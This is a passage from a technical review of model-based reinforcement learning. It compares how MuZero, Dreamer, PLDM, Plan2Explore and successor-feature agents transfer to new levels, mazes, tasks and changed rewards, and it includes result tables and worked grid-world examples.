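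The comparison gives both agents the same amount of data but not equal computation. MuZero searches before every move, and this version also keeps rerunning the search on stored experience to improve its training targets. Anand and colleagues did not report how well the Q-learning agent would perform with the same computing budget.

### Ten levels or five hundred

Anand and colleagues repeated the MuZero experiments with different numbers of training levels. The scores on new levels were:

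| Training levels | MuZero | + reconstruction | + contrastive | + self-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With ten levels, self-supervision added at most 0.06, although all the agents scored around 0.7 on the ten training levels. A likely reason for the small gain is that a self-supervised loss teaches general rules only if the network needs them to make good predictions. With ten levels, a large network can recognize which level it is in and recall what comes next, which doesn't help in a new level. With 100 or more, learning how walls, enemies and jumps work in general becomes easier than memorizing each level. The figures for 10 and 100 levels come from a single run of each agent, so the small differences between losses in those rows mean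 little.

Because of this interaction, a researcher who tested self-supervision on a single fixed environment, as is common in reinforcement learning, could conclude that it makes little difference to generalization. Anand and colleagues also found that when two agents scored equally on their training levels, the one with self-supervision generally did better on new levels.

DreamerV3's Procgen scores belong with the last row of the table. Hafner and colleagues used the hard setting with an unlimited supply of levels, 50 million frames per game, and one run per game. Dreamer matched phasic policy gradient, a model-free algorithm tuned for Procgen, and outperformed PPO and Rainbow, which are also model-free. Most of the levels an agent plays under this protocol are new to it, so it can't succeed by memorizing them. But it is trained and scored on the same range of levels, with none held out,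 so the scores measure how well Dreamer learns a wide range of levels from a fixed number of frames. MuZero's score rose from 0.50 to 0.68 when Anand and colleagues removed the limit of 500 levels, so scores from the two protocols are not comparable.

Dreamer also uses different networks from the agents it was compared with, so even its advantage over PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. It only matched phasic policy gradient, so these results give no evidence that a strong score on Procgen requires a world model. In a test similar to the earlier one on DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues used 14 tasks from several benchmarks and again found that blocking the reconstruction signal hurt the agent much more than blocking the task signals. As in the MuZero experiments, learning to predict observations seems to matter largely because of the features it produces.

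### New tasks for a robot arm

New levels keep the goal of the game the same. Anand and colleagues also tested transfer to new goals in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its easiest benchmark, ML-1, only the position of the goal changes. MuZero succeeded every time on all three ML-1 tasks, and Q-learning succeeded at least 97.5 per cent of the time, so the benchmark was too easy to show much difference between them.

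ML-10 and ML-45 train an agent on 10 or 45 tasks and then test it on tasks with other reward functions. Anand and colleagues trained agents on camera images for 50 million frames, then tested them first without further training and again after 10 million steps of fine-tuning on the test tasks.

| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero + reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
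| ML-10, new tasks, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| ML-10, new tasks, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| ML-45, new tasks, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| ML-45, new tasks, fine-tuned | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero had a large relative advantage in zero-shot performance on ML-10, but it still failed on nearly three-quarters of its attempts. On ML-45, its lead was only 7 points on new tasks, compared with 21 points on the training tasks. After fine-tuning on ML-45, Q-learning was slightly ahead of plain MuZero, though MuZero learned a little faster. The ML-10 figures for MuZero, with and without reconstruction, come from only two runs each.

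Self-supervision had helped a lot on Procgen but gave no consistent benefit here. Reconstruction made little difference to the zero-shot results, and the contrastive and self-predictive losses lowered them. On ML-10, MuZero's success rate after fine-tuning fell from 94.1 per cent to 60.0 per cent with the contrastive loss and 51.3 per cent with the self-predictive loss.

Anand and colleagues suggest four reasons why MuZero's knowledge transferred so weakly. The training data come from an agent pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate in the situations that matter for a new task. The model also learns from task-specific signals, so it may represent mainly the features that the training tasks reward. The main obstacle may be exploration, because an agent that knows how its arm moves must still discover what the new task rewards. Finally, MuZero's input covers only the last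 15 frames, which may be too few to infer the task from past rewards.

Because of the exploration problem, these experiments are a poor test of how well a planner can reuse its model. The agents did not receive the new reward function, so MuZero had to rely on reward and value predictions it had learned from other tasks.

### How much does the search itself contribute?

MuZero uses search to improve its training and to choose its moves at test time, and the Procgen experiments do not separate the two effects. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) had already separated them in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using eight environments that included two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and simulated robots. They built versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not others, and scored each on a scale where a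 random policy is 0% and full MuZero is 100%.

A version of the agent that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and never searched to choose a move, reached a median score of 46.7 per cent. Using a full search only to compute the targets raised the median to 68.5 per cent, while using search only to choose actions during training, which gives the agent better experience to learn from, raised it to 66.7 per cent. Using both raised it to 90.3 per cent, even though the agent chose its moves at test time with the policy network alone. Search at test time accounted for the remaining difference. It helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, but only a little in most other environments.

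More search at test time did not help much either. When Hamrick and colleagues increased the number of simulations to 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with MuZero's usual number, possibly because the model's errors compounded. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator removed those errors but improved the score by only about 2 points. Deep search was seldom necessary during training, and looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance even in Go.

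In all of these tests, the agent was in the environment it had trained in, where a well-trained policy leaves little for search to improve. Planning should help more in an unfamiliar environment. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with generated mazes. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from the same generator and some from a different one. Searching with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that.

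Search helped more when it used the true simulator instead of the learned model, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But the improvement levelled off far below the score of an agent trained on the test mazes. Since the simulator is correct in every maze, errors in the dynamics can't explain this shortfall. The search also depends on a policy network to propose promising moves and a value network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and both had learned from the training mazes.

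Another test shows how much the search relies on those two networks. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of using the policy to guide the search. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. The value network was apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search kept choosing actions based on those bad estimates.

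Hamrick and colleagues give a reason to doubt that models bring generalization. If the policy and value networks do not generalize to a new maze, search guided by them will do badly however good the model is. If they do generalize, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model. The overall pattern did not change when Hamrick and colleagues reran some of their experiments with a model that also learned to reconstruct observations, which suggests that the results are not just due to MuZero's value-equivalent model being a poor choice for unfamiliar mazes. The argument applies less well to a planner that has no learned policy or value function.

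### Planning in mazes missing from the data

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a planner, called Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), and compared it with five model-free methods. They used 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments, in which the agent is a point that moves around a map viewed from above. The data contain observations and actions but no rewards, and the agent can't collect more.

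PLDM is a joint-embedding model with an encoder h and a predictor f for the next latent state. One of the training terms that guard against collapse requires a small network to recover the action from two successive latent states. At test time the agent receives its current observation s₀ and an observation s_g of the goal. It predicts the result of a sequence of H actions by setting ẑ₀ = h(s₀) and applying the predictor repeatedly:

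ẑ_{t+1} = f(ẑ_t, a_t)

It then looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost:

Cost(a₀, …, a_{H−1}) = ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₁‖ + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ_H‖

Each term is the distance in latent space between the goal and the predicted position at one step, so a sequence that approaches the goal sooner has a lower total. The search uses the same sampling procedure as TD-MPC2, and the agent replans as it moves.

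Four of the five model-free methods learn a policy that takes a goal as an extra input. GCBC imitates the recorded actions that led to a given state. GCIQL learns values for reaching goals, and HIQL does the same but uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them. CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states by contrasting true pairs with false ones. HILP instead learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving in any direction in that space.

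To test layout transfer, Sobal and colleagues generated mazes on a four-by-four grid, with each cell either a wall or open space. The agent saw an image of the whole maze and knew its own velocity. Each training set contained a million transitions from random actions, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes. The tests used mazes not in the training set, with the goal at least three cells from the start.

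PLDM did best, finding its way through new mazes even after training on only five. The model-free methods mostly failed with so few training mazes, although every method succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when Sobal and colleagues trained and tested it on one fixed layout. They also counted how many cells in each test maze differed from the most similar training maze. As this number grew, the model-free methods succeeded less often, while PLDM continued to succeed.

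Young and colleagues had expected a similar result from decision-time planning. The result here also fits the argument that dynamics are local, since five mazes contain many examples of how the agent moves near a wall but only five of how the best route depends on the layout.

The model's design probably helped too. In the mazes, PLDM's latent state is a map-like 26-by-26 grid of features, and the predictor updates each position mainly from its neighbours, which builds in the assumption that physics is local. None of the five other methods plans, and none uses PLDM's latent state as the input to a policy, so the experiment can't separate the contribution of planning from that of this representation.

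PLDM needs its encoder and predictor to work in a new maze, but unlike the Minipacman agents, it has no policy or value network that could bias its search towards behaviour learned in the old ones. However, its task is also easier, because it has to reach a visible goal in a still maze, whereas a Minipacman agent has to avoid randomly moving ghosts as well.

### Small, poor and plentiful data

The other experiments in the comparison show when the planner's advantage disappears. Most of them use Two-Rooms, a fixed layout with one wall and one door, where the agent has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. The standard dataset has 3 million transitions from agents that tend to keep moving in one direction. In a second dataset of the same size, no trajectory passes through the door.

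| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, PLDM came last, behind even simple imitation. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the model-free methods benefit from the quality of the recorded routes, while PLDM uses them only to learn how the environment responds to actions.

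When no training trajectory went through the door, PLDM did better than the four goal-conditioned methods, but its success rate fell by more than half, while HILP's did not fall. The data lacked the transitions a planner needs to get from one room to the other. PLDM's predictor in Two-Rooms is a recurrent network without the map-like structure of the maze version, so it had less built-in help in predicting what happens in the doorway. A model can combine familiar movements into new routes, but it can still fail when the data have a gap at a crucial point.

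With only a few thousand transitions, PLDM reached the goal in almost half of its attempts, more than any model-free method, while HILP needed considerably more data than the others. PLDM and HILP did best when the data came from completely random movements, which mostly left the agent near its starting point. The goal-conditioned methods take their training goals from later in the same trajectory, so they had few examples of distant goals. They failed for the same reason when Sobal and colleagues cut the recorded episodes to 16 steps, since the hardest journeys take about 90. PLDM could learn the dynamics from short episodes and plan the longer route itself.

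Sobal and colleagues then changed the task without retraining anything. A second agent chased the first, which had to stay away from it for 100 steps. For PLDM, they supplied the pursuer's position as the goal and reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner searched for actions that increased the distance. For HILP, they reversed the direction given to the policy. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept farther from the pursuer. The goal-conditioned policies could not be tested because the only instruction they accept is a state to reach. This is a mild test of reward transfer, since the new task reversed the old objective but kept the same measure of distance.

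All of these results come from a point moving through simple maps with deterministic dynamics, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results carry over to physical robots. With planning, PLDM also took 13.4 seconds per 200-step episode in Two-Rooms, while GCIQL took 0.12 seconds. The model-free policies could not use extra time, so the comparison does not separate the effect of planning from the effect of added computation. The Minipacman results suggest that computation alone does not explain the difference, since MuZero got worse in new mazes when it searched longer with its learned model.

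### Avoiding the cost of search

Where speed matters, Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to reproduce the planner's choices. Another option is to train the policy in imagination on a wide enough variety of situations. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) does this with a world model learned from a fixed dataset of procedurally generated environments. It applies PLR to the model's rollouts so that the agent practises on the imagined situations it can learn most from, and reports that this improves generalization to unseen tasks. A curriculum can make better use of what the model has learned, but it can't add kinds of level that are missing from both the data and the model.

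A language model can also learn an environment's dynamics before it learns to act. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trains agents with SPA, which first fine-tunes a language model to predict states and transitions, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the same network. The policy therefore starts partly from a learned world model, much like the model loss that Anand and colleagues added to Q-learning.

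An agent trained with SPA on six-by-six Sokoban puzzles with one box outperformed a baseline on ten-by-ten puzzles with two boxes, although the baseline had trained directly on the larger puzzles. This is a substantial change of layout, but the agents differed in the puzzles they trained on as well as in their knowledge of the dynamics. An agent new to Sokoban rarely solves a hard puzzle by chance and so receives little reward to learn from, so starting with easy puzzles may itself be an advantage. Training two agents on the small puzzles, one with the world-modelling stage and one without, and testing both on the large puzzles would separate the two effects.

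## Does a learned model help when the reward changes?

If the task changes but the dynamics stay the same, an agent can in principle keep its transition model and replace only the reward. For example, when Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of their planner's cost, the agent switched from seeking a goal to avoiding a pursuer without retraining. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the first demonstration of this reuse to a 1997 paper by Atkeson and Santamaria, who changed the reward function in a pendulum swing-up task after 100 trials. Their model-based agent adapted much faster and needed less new data.

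### Moving the goal on the grid

Suppose the rewards change in the four-by-four grid. Entering the dock in the northeast corner still ends the episode but now gives a reward of 0, and entering the southeast corner now ends the episode with a reward of 1. All 56 entries in the robot's model still give the right destination, and only four give the wrong reward: the two steps into the dock and the two steps into the southeast corner.

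Once it has corrected those entries, the agent can recompute the values without moving the robot. It sets them all to zero and applies the Bellman equation to every cell repeatedly. After one sweep, the two cells next to the new goal have a value of 1. After two, their neighbours have 0.9, and after six, every cell has the correct value. The value of the start is now 0.81 instead of 0.59.

Now 52 of a model-free agent's 56 action-values are wrong. The other four belong to the southeast corner, where the robot no longer acts. In the cell just north of the new goal, the stored values are 0.9 for a step north and 0.73 for a step south, while the correct values are 0.81 and 1. A robot following the old policy therefore moves away from a reward in the next cell. Q-learning has to correct these errors through experience, and each update passes the new information back only one step.

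A replay buffer narrows this gap, because a model-free agent that is given the new reward function can relabel its stored transitions and learn new values from them. Successor features are another way to avoid relearning every value.

### Exploring before the task is known

An agent can reuse its model for a new reward only if the model is accurate in the states the agent must visit to earn that reward. A robot that learned its model on the way to the dock may never have seen the southeast corner. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) therefore let an agent explore before giving it a task.

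Their agent, Plan2Explore, is based on an early version of Dreamer. Alongside the world model, it trains five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and action. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions differ on unfamiliar transitions. The agent's reward for exploring is the variance of these predictions:

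D(s, a) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_k (μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

Here K is the number of networks, μ_k is network k's prediction, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The agent trains its exploration policy in imagination, so it can head for informative places it has not yet visited. Ordinary curiosity methods reward prediction error, which an agent can measure only after it arrives. Prediction error also stays high wherever the environment is random, whereas the disagreement between the five networks eventually disappears as they converge on the same average.

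After the agent explores, Sekar and colleagues give it a reward function. The agent uses this function to label its stored experience with rewards, trains a reward predictor on the labels, and trains a new policy inside the world model. They tested this on simulated robots and mechanisms from the DeepMind Control Suite, with camera images as the agent's only input. The agent can earn at most 1,000 points per episode.

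In the zero-shot test, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps and received no further experience. In the few-shot test, they explored for one million steps and then collected 150,000 more with the task reward. Dreamer, the reference, had the same total experience but received the task reward throughout.

| Agent | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
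| Curiosity (prediction error) | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with task reward | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81 per cent of Dreamer's average score in the zero-shot test and 92 per cent in the few-shot test. Most of this difference comes from the choice of tasks, because Plan2Explore's zero-shot average on the eight few-shot tasks was already 637, or 91 per cent of Dreamer's 702. Plan2Explore did much worse than Dreamer on some tasks, such as Quadruped Walk, where it scored 183 to Dreamer's 921, but it beat Dreamer by 433 to 337 on Hopper Hop. On four of the 20 tasks, random exploration led to a better score than Plan2Explore.

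Planning the exploration made a large difference. A version that looked for disagreement only one step beyond its stored experience averaged 259 in the few-shot test.

All the agents in the table use Dreamer's world model, so the scores compare ways of collecting data. In a further experiment, Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then gave it reward functions for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. It did about as badly on these new tasks as an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. A world model was not enough for reward transfer when the agent had collected its data for one task.

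### Pretraining with and without a model

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), Walker, Vértes and colleagues compared model-based and model-free agents, using the self-predictive MuZero and the matched Q-learning agent of Anand and colleagues. Both agents first trained on an exploration reward alone. The researchers then transferred the networks to an agent of either type and trained it on the task reward.

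One of the environments was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 possible achievements. Pretraining lasted 150 million steps and fine-tuning one million. The final rewards were:

| | Fine-tuned as MuZero | Fine-tuned as Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained as MuZero | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Pretrained as Q-learning | 9.3 | 6.9 |

MuZero without pretraining reached 8.5. Using the model in both stages was also best on Crafter's official score, which gives more weight to difficult achievements, although the other three combinations ranked in a different order. Part of the advantage comes from better data, since MuZero also explored more effectively. DreamerV3 reached 11.7 with a million steps and no pretraining, so the choice of agent mattered nearly as much as the long exploration phase.

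Transfer was weaker elsewhere. On RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles objects on a table, pretraining sped up learning but didn't raise the final success rate above that of MuZero trained from scratch. On new Meta-World tasks, which include unfamiliar objects, the pretrained MuZero was ahead only for about the first 20 million frames.

Later work has applied reward-free pretraining to other domains. *InDRiVE* (2025) pretrains DreamerV3 on simulated driving, then adds a reward predictor and trains a driving policy in imagination, usually with the dynamics model frozen. Its zero-shot test runs the exploration policy in unfamiliar towns without introducing a new reward, so it is closer to a test of layout transfer.

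*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards in a common framework based on DreamerV3. On control tasks with body sensors, many of them produced zero-shot scores as high as those of an agent trained with the task reward. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best reached only 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Curiosity rewards did best overall, and simple versions often matched more elaborate ones.

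The few-shot results in Craftax were stronger. The best agent explored for five million steps, then kept its world model and stored experience but started with a new policy. After 500,000 steps with the task reward, it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. That is fewer than the 5.5 million steps the pretrained agent used in total, so pretraining saves experience only if the same pretraining is used for several tasks.

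Keller and colleagues also varied how long they trained the new policy inside the frozen model before moving it to the real task. In a walking task with camera images, more training inside the model always helped. In Craftax, increasing it from 50,000 to 500,000 updates brought no further zero-shot gain and made later adaptation much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar states well but not the transitions needed for further progress, so extra training tied the policy to what the model already covered.

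### A reward that changes without notice

In the experiments so far, the agent starts a new training stage when the task changes. An agent in the real world may have to notice the change itself. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), based on experiments that detect planning in animals and people. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) later simplified the test.

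The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart from each other. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Training has up to three phases:

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Starting points in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In phase 1, the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. In phase 2, it can discover that the reward at T1 is now only 1, but it can't practise the route to T2. An agent with an accurate model doesn't need that practice, because it can combine the new reward at T1 with what it learned about T2 in phase 1.

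Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much training an agent needed in phase 3 before it reliably went to T2, counting training steps weighted by the fraction of test episodes that missed T2. On a 25-by-4 grid, a planner with a tabular model scored zero, the best possible score, even when irrelevant variables slowed its learning. Q-learning scored about 39,500 and Sarsa, another model-free method, about 14,900. Wan and colleagues replaced this measure with a yes-or-no criterion, under which an agent is adaptive if its average return, from starting points across the whole environment, is close to optimal in both phase 1 and phase 2.

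MuZero did not adapt effectively in the original test, a version of the Mountain Car problem. Wan and colleagues then tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, a related agent that plans at decision time, on a simulated two-link arm with two targets. Both agents learned well in phase 1 but failed in phase 2.

### Why the agents failed, and some repairs

Wan and colleagues reproduced two causes of failure on the grid, using three table-based agents that learned equally well in phase 1. One updated only the value of the cell it was in, so during phase 2 it corrected values inside the zone and left the rest of the grid unchanged. Only the agent that updated randomly chosen cells adapted. Wan and colleagues believe that updating only visited states partly explains MuZero's failure, because MuZero computes new value targets only for those states.

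The third agent predicted the state and reward two steps ahead from the current state and one action. The second action came from the agent's policy, so by the end of phase 1 the model's predictions reflected the policy's tendency to walk towards T1. Nothing in phase 2 could correct those predictions outside the zone. In phase 2, Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while both failing agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

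The deep agents failed because of their replay buffers. With a large buffer, the old reward of 4 at T1 remained in the training data alongside the new reward of 1. When Wan and colleagues cleared the buffer between phases, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but got the rest of the environment wrong. It no longer had data from outside the zone, and neural networks tend to forget what they stop training on (catastrophic forgetting). PlaNet makes a new plan at every step, but this didn't help because its reward predictions were wrong. An agent that received the new reward function could avoid both outdated rewards and forgetting by relabeling its old experience, as Plan2Explore does.

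The fix that Wan and colleagues proposed works for linear models. Adaptive linear Dyna represents each state by a few active features out of many, so learning about one region barely affects others, and it plans from states it has visited. It came close to the optimum in phase 2 of Mountain Car, including versions with random transitions, but a neural version of the same agent still failed.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), when a new transition arrives and its neighbourhood is full, the agent deletes the oldest transition nearby instead of the oldest in the whole buffer. It judges nearness with a network trained to place states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. New rewards then replace old ones at T1, and the data about T2 stay in the buffer.

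With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all adapted. In Mountain Car, the agent needed only about 30,000 stored transitions, while with the best ordinary buffer it stored 4.5 million and still failed to adapt. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the correct value was 1. With a small one, it predicted 1 but forgot the reward at T2. With local forgetting, it predicted both rewards correctly.

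Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, group states by reward and give each group its own model and buffer. When a classifier detects an unusual reward, the agent clears the affected group's buffer and retrains only that group's model. The same approach also made Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adaptive. The design suits the test well because the reward changes in only one of a few rewarding regions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues likewise caution that they considered only reward changes, in environments that are easy to explore. In the arm task, for example, the goal was on average about 25 actions away.

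### What value-equivalent models leave out

A better replay buffer can't restore information that the model never had to represent. This puts value-equivalent models at a disadvantage when the reward changes. Let P_π be the true transition matrix under policy π, and P̃_π the model's version. If the reward is known, the definition given by Grimm and colleagues requires P̃_π v = P_π v for each policy π and function v in the training sets. When a new reward replaces the old one, the model's error in one Bellman update is

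γ (P̃_π − P_π) v

The reward cancels out, so the update is still exact for the functions the model was trained on, but the new task's value functions may not be among them. The grid model that merged two equally valuable cells fails this way when the reward moves to the southeast corner. The two cells then differ in value, and any single value assigned to both is wrong by at least 0.17 for one of them.

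The new reward may also depend on something missing from the latent state. If a mug on the floor never affected the robot's reward, a value-equivalent model doesn't have to record the mug's location. If it doesn't, a new reward predictor that uses only the latent state can't learn to predict the reward for fetching the mug.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in practice. The way MuZero updates values is another likely cause of its failure in the LoCA test, and Walker and colleagues tested a version with an extra loss that made its model more than value-equivalent. Keller and colleagues found that models trained to reconstruct images generally did better zero-shot than models without a decoder. But the models without a decoder predicted or matched encodings rather than values, and one of them transferred well when the input came from body sensors.

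In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue that neural world models tend to learn latent states tied to the training task. Their model predicts reward only from a set of symbolic variables within the latent state, but uses the whole state for reconstruction. The agent can then adapt zero-shot to any reward defined on those variables. A reward that depends on anything else would still require a new model.

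### Finding the new reward

An agent can't learn which outcomes are rewarded from a model of the dynamics, even a perfect one. Someone who fully understands how a four-digit combination lock works still needs about 5,000 attempts on average to open it. If the grid robot finds that the dock no longer gives a reward, it can use its model to plan a short tour of the other cells, but not to predict which of them is rewarded. Anand and colleagues suspected the same problem in their Meta-World tests.

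Supplying the reward function helps only if the stored experience contains examples of success. In Cartpole Swingup, one of the Plan2Explore tasks, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. A sparse version of the task gives no reward for partial progress. Agents that explored at random scored 516 on the ordinary version but only 95 on the sparse one. Dreamer, which had the task reward throughout, scored 856 and 790 respectively, so the sparse version is not much harder to master. Random actions seldom bring the pole upright, so the reward predictor gets few positive examples and the dynamics model gets little data about balancing. Plan2Explore's wider exploration raised the sparse score to 603.

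Walker and colleagues did not supply a reward function, so their agents had to find each reward by acting. When the researchers transferred MuZero's components separately in Crafter, the dynamics model and the exploration policy both improved learning on the new task. The old reward and value predictions, which MuZero had learned for novelty, did not help.

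## Can successor features transfer to new rewards without step-by-step planning?

When the reward changes, an agent with a world model still has to plan again or retrain its policy. Successor features avoid most of this work. The agent learns in advance how much of each feature a policy will encounter in the long run. Given a new reward, the agent multiplies each total by that feature's weight in the reward and adds up the results to get the policy's value.

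### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a transition as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the transition, and w is a list of weights. Suppose a robot collects cans and bottles. The features φ are (1, 0) when it picks up a can, (0, 1) when it picks up a bottle, and (0, 0) otherwise. The weights w are the prices of a can and a bottle, so a change in prices changes only w.

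If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of successive transitions, starting with the one that follows action a in state s, then the action-value of a policy π is

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w

The second line follows because w is the same at every step. The vector ψ contains the successor features, which for the beach robot are the discounted numbers of cans and bottles it can expect to collect. They obey a Bellman equation in which φ takes the place of the reward:

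ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

An agent can learn successor features with ordinary temporal-difference methods. The idea comes from Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993), which has one feature per state and therefore counts discounted visits to each state. If the agent isn't given the weights for a new reward, it can estimate them by regression from the rewards it observes.

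### Choosing among stored policies

The product ψ · w gives the value of an old policy under the new reward, but that policy may now be a poor one. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies and combine them by generalized policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^{π_i}(s, a) · w

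Suppose the beach robot has two stored policies, one for collecting cans and one for collecting bottles, and can choose between actions a1 and a2. The table gives the successor features and the values for three sets of prices.

| | ψ (cans, bottles) | w = (1, 0.5) | w = (0.2, 1) | w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, action a1 | (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Policy 1, action a2 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 1.4 | −3 |
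| Policy 2, action a1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 2.2 | −3 |
| Policy 2, action a2 | (0, 6) | 3 | 6 | −6 |

With w = (1, 0.5), the highest value is 5, so the robot takes a1. With w = (0.2, 1), the highest is 6, so it takes a2. The robot repeats the comparison in each new state and may switch between policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, and it can be better than all of them.

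In the last column, the robot receives a reward of −1 for each item it disposes of, so it would do best to leave everything on the beach and earn 0. But both stored policies collect litter and have an estimated value of −3, so GPI guarantees nothing better than −3. A planner with an accurate model could discover that the robot can earn 0 by standing still.

A second theorem limits how much the agent can lose on a new task with weights w. Let w_j be the weights for which stored policy j is optimal, φ_max the greatest length of a feature vector, and ε the largest error in the stored policies' estimated values on the new task. Then

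Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) (φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

The guarantee is strongest when the agent has already solved a task with similar weights. Suppose policy 1 is optimal for (1, 0), policy 2 is optimal for (0, 1), γ is 0.9, and the stored values are exact. The bounds for the three sets of prices are 10, 4 and about 45, which are very loose. No policy can collect more than five discounted cans or six discounted bottles from this state, so the best policy under the first prices is worth at most 5 + 3 = 8. The robot gets at least 5, so it falls short of the best policy by at most 3, compared with the bound of 10.

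Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a building with four rooms, where an agent collected or avoided three types of object on its way to a goal. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, Q-learning with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way. That simpler method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agents kept learning during each task, so the returns reflect faster learning as well as immediate transfer.

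In a second test, a simulated arm with two joints trained to reach four of 12 targets, and its performance on the other eight improved too. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had built the test tasks into the representation.

### Between a model and a value function

Like a world model, successor features separate the dynamics from the reward. A world model predicts the result of one step for any action, so a planner can combine its predictions into routes that no policy has ever followed. Successor features are instead sums over future steps under a particular policy. An agent using them avoids rollouts and their compounding errors, but it can't recover the individual steps from the sum to build new routes.

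The four-by-four grid illustrates this limitation. Suppose the robot has stored one policy, which goes north when possible and east otherwise. This policy reaches the dock in the northeast corner from every cell. The robot's two features record entering the dock and entering the southeast corner. When the reward moves to the southeast corner, the second successor feature is 1 for the two steps into that corner and 0 for every other step, because the stored policy never goes there from elsewhere. The robot acts correctly in the two neighbouring cells, but in all the others, all four actions have a value of zero. With the transition model, six sweeps of the Bellman equation gave the correct value in every cell.

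*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that successor features also become inaccurate when the dynamics change, because they depend on both the policy and the transitions. A new wall changes only a few entries in a tabular world model, but it can invalidate the successor features of every state from which the stored policy would have crossed that spot.

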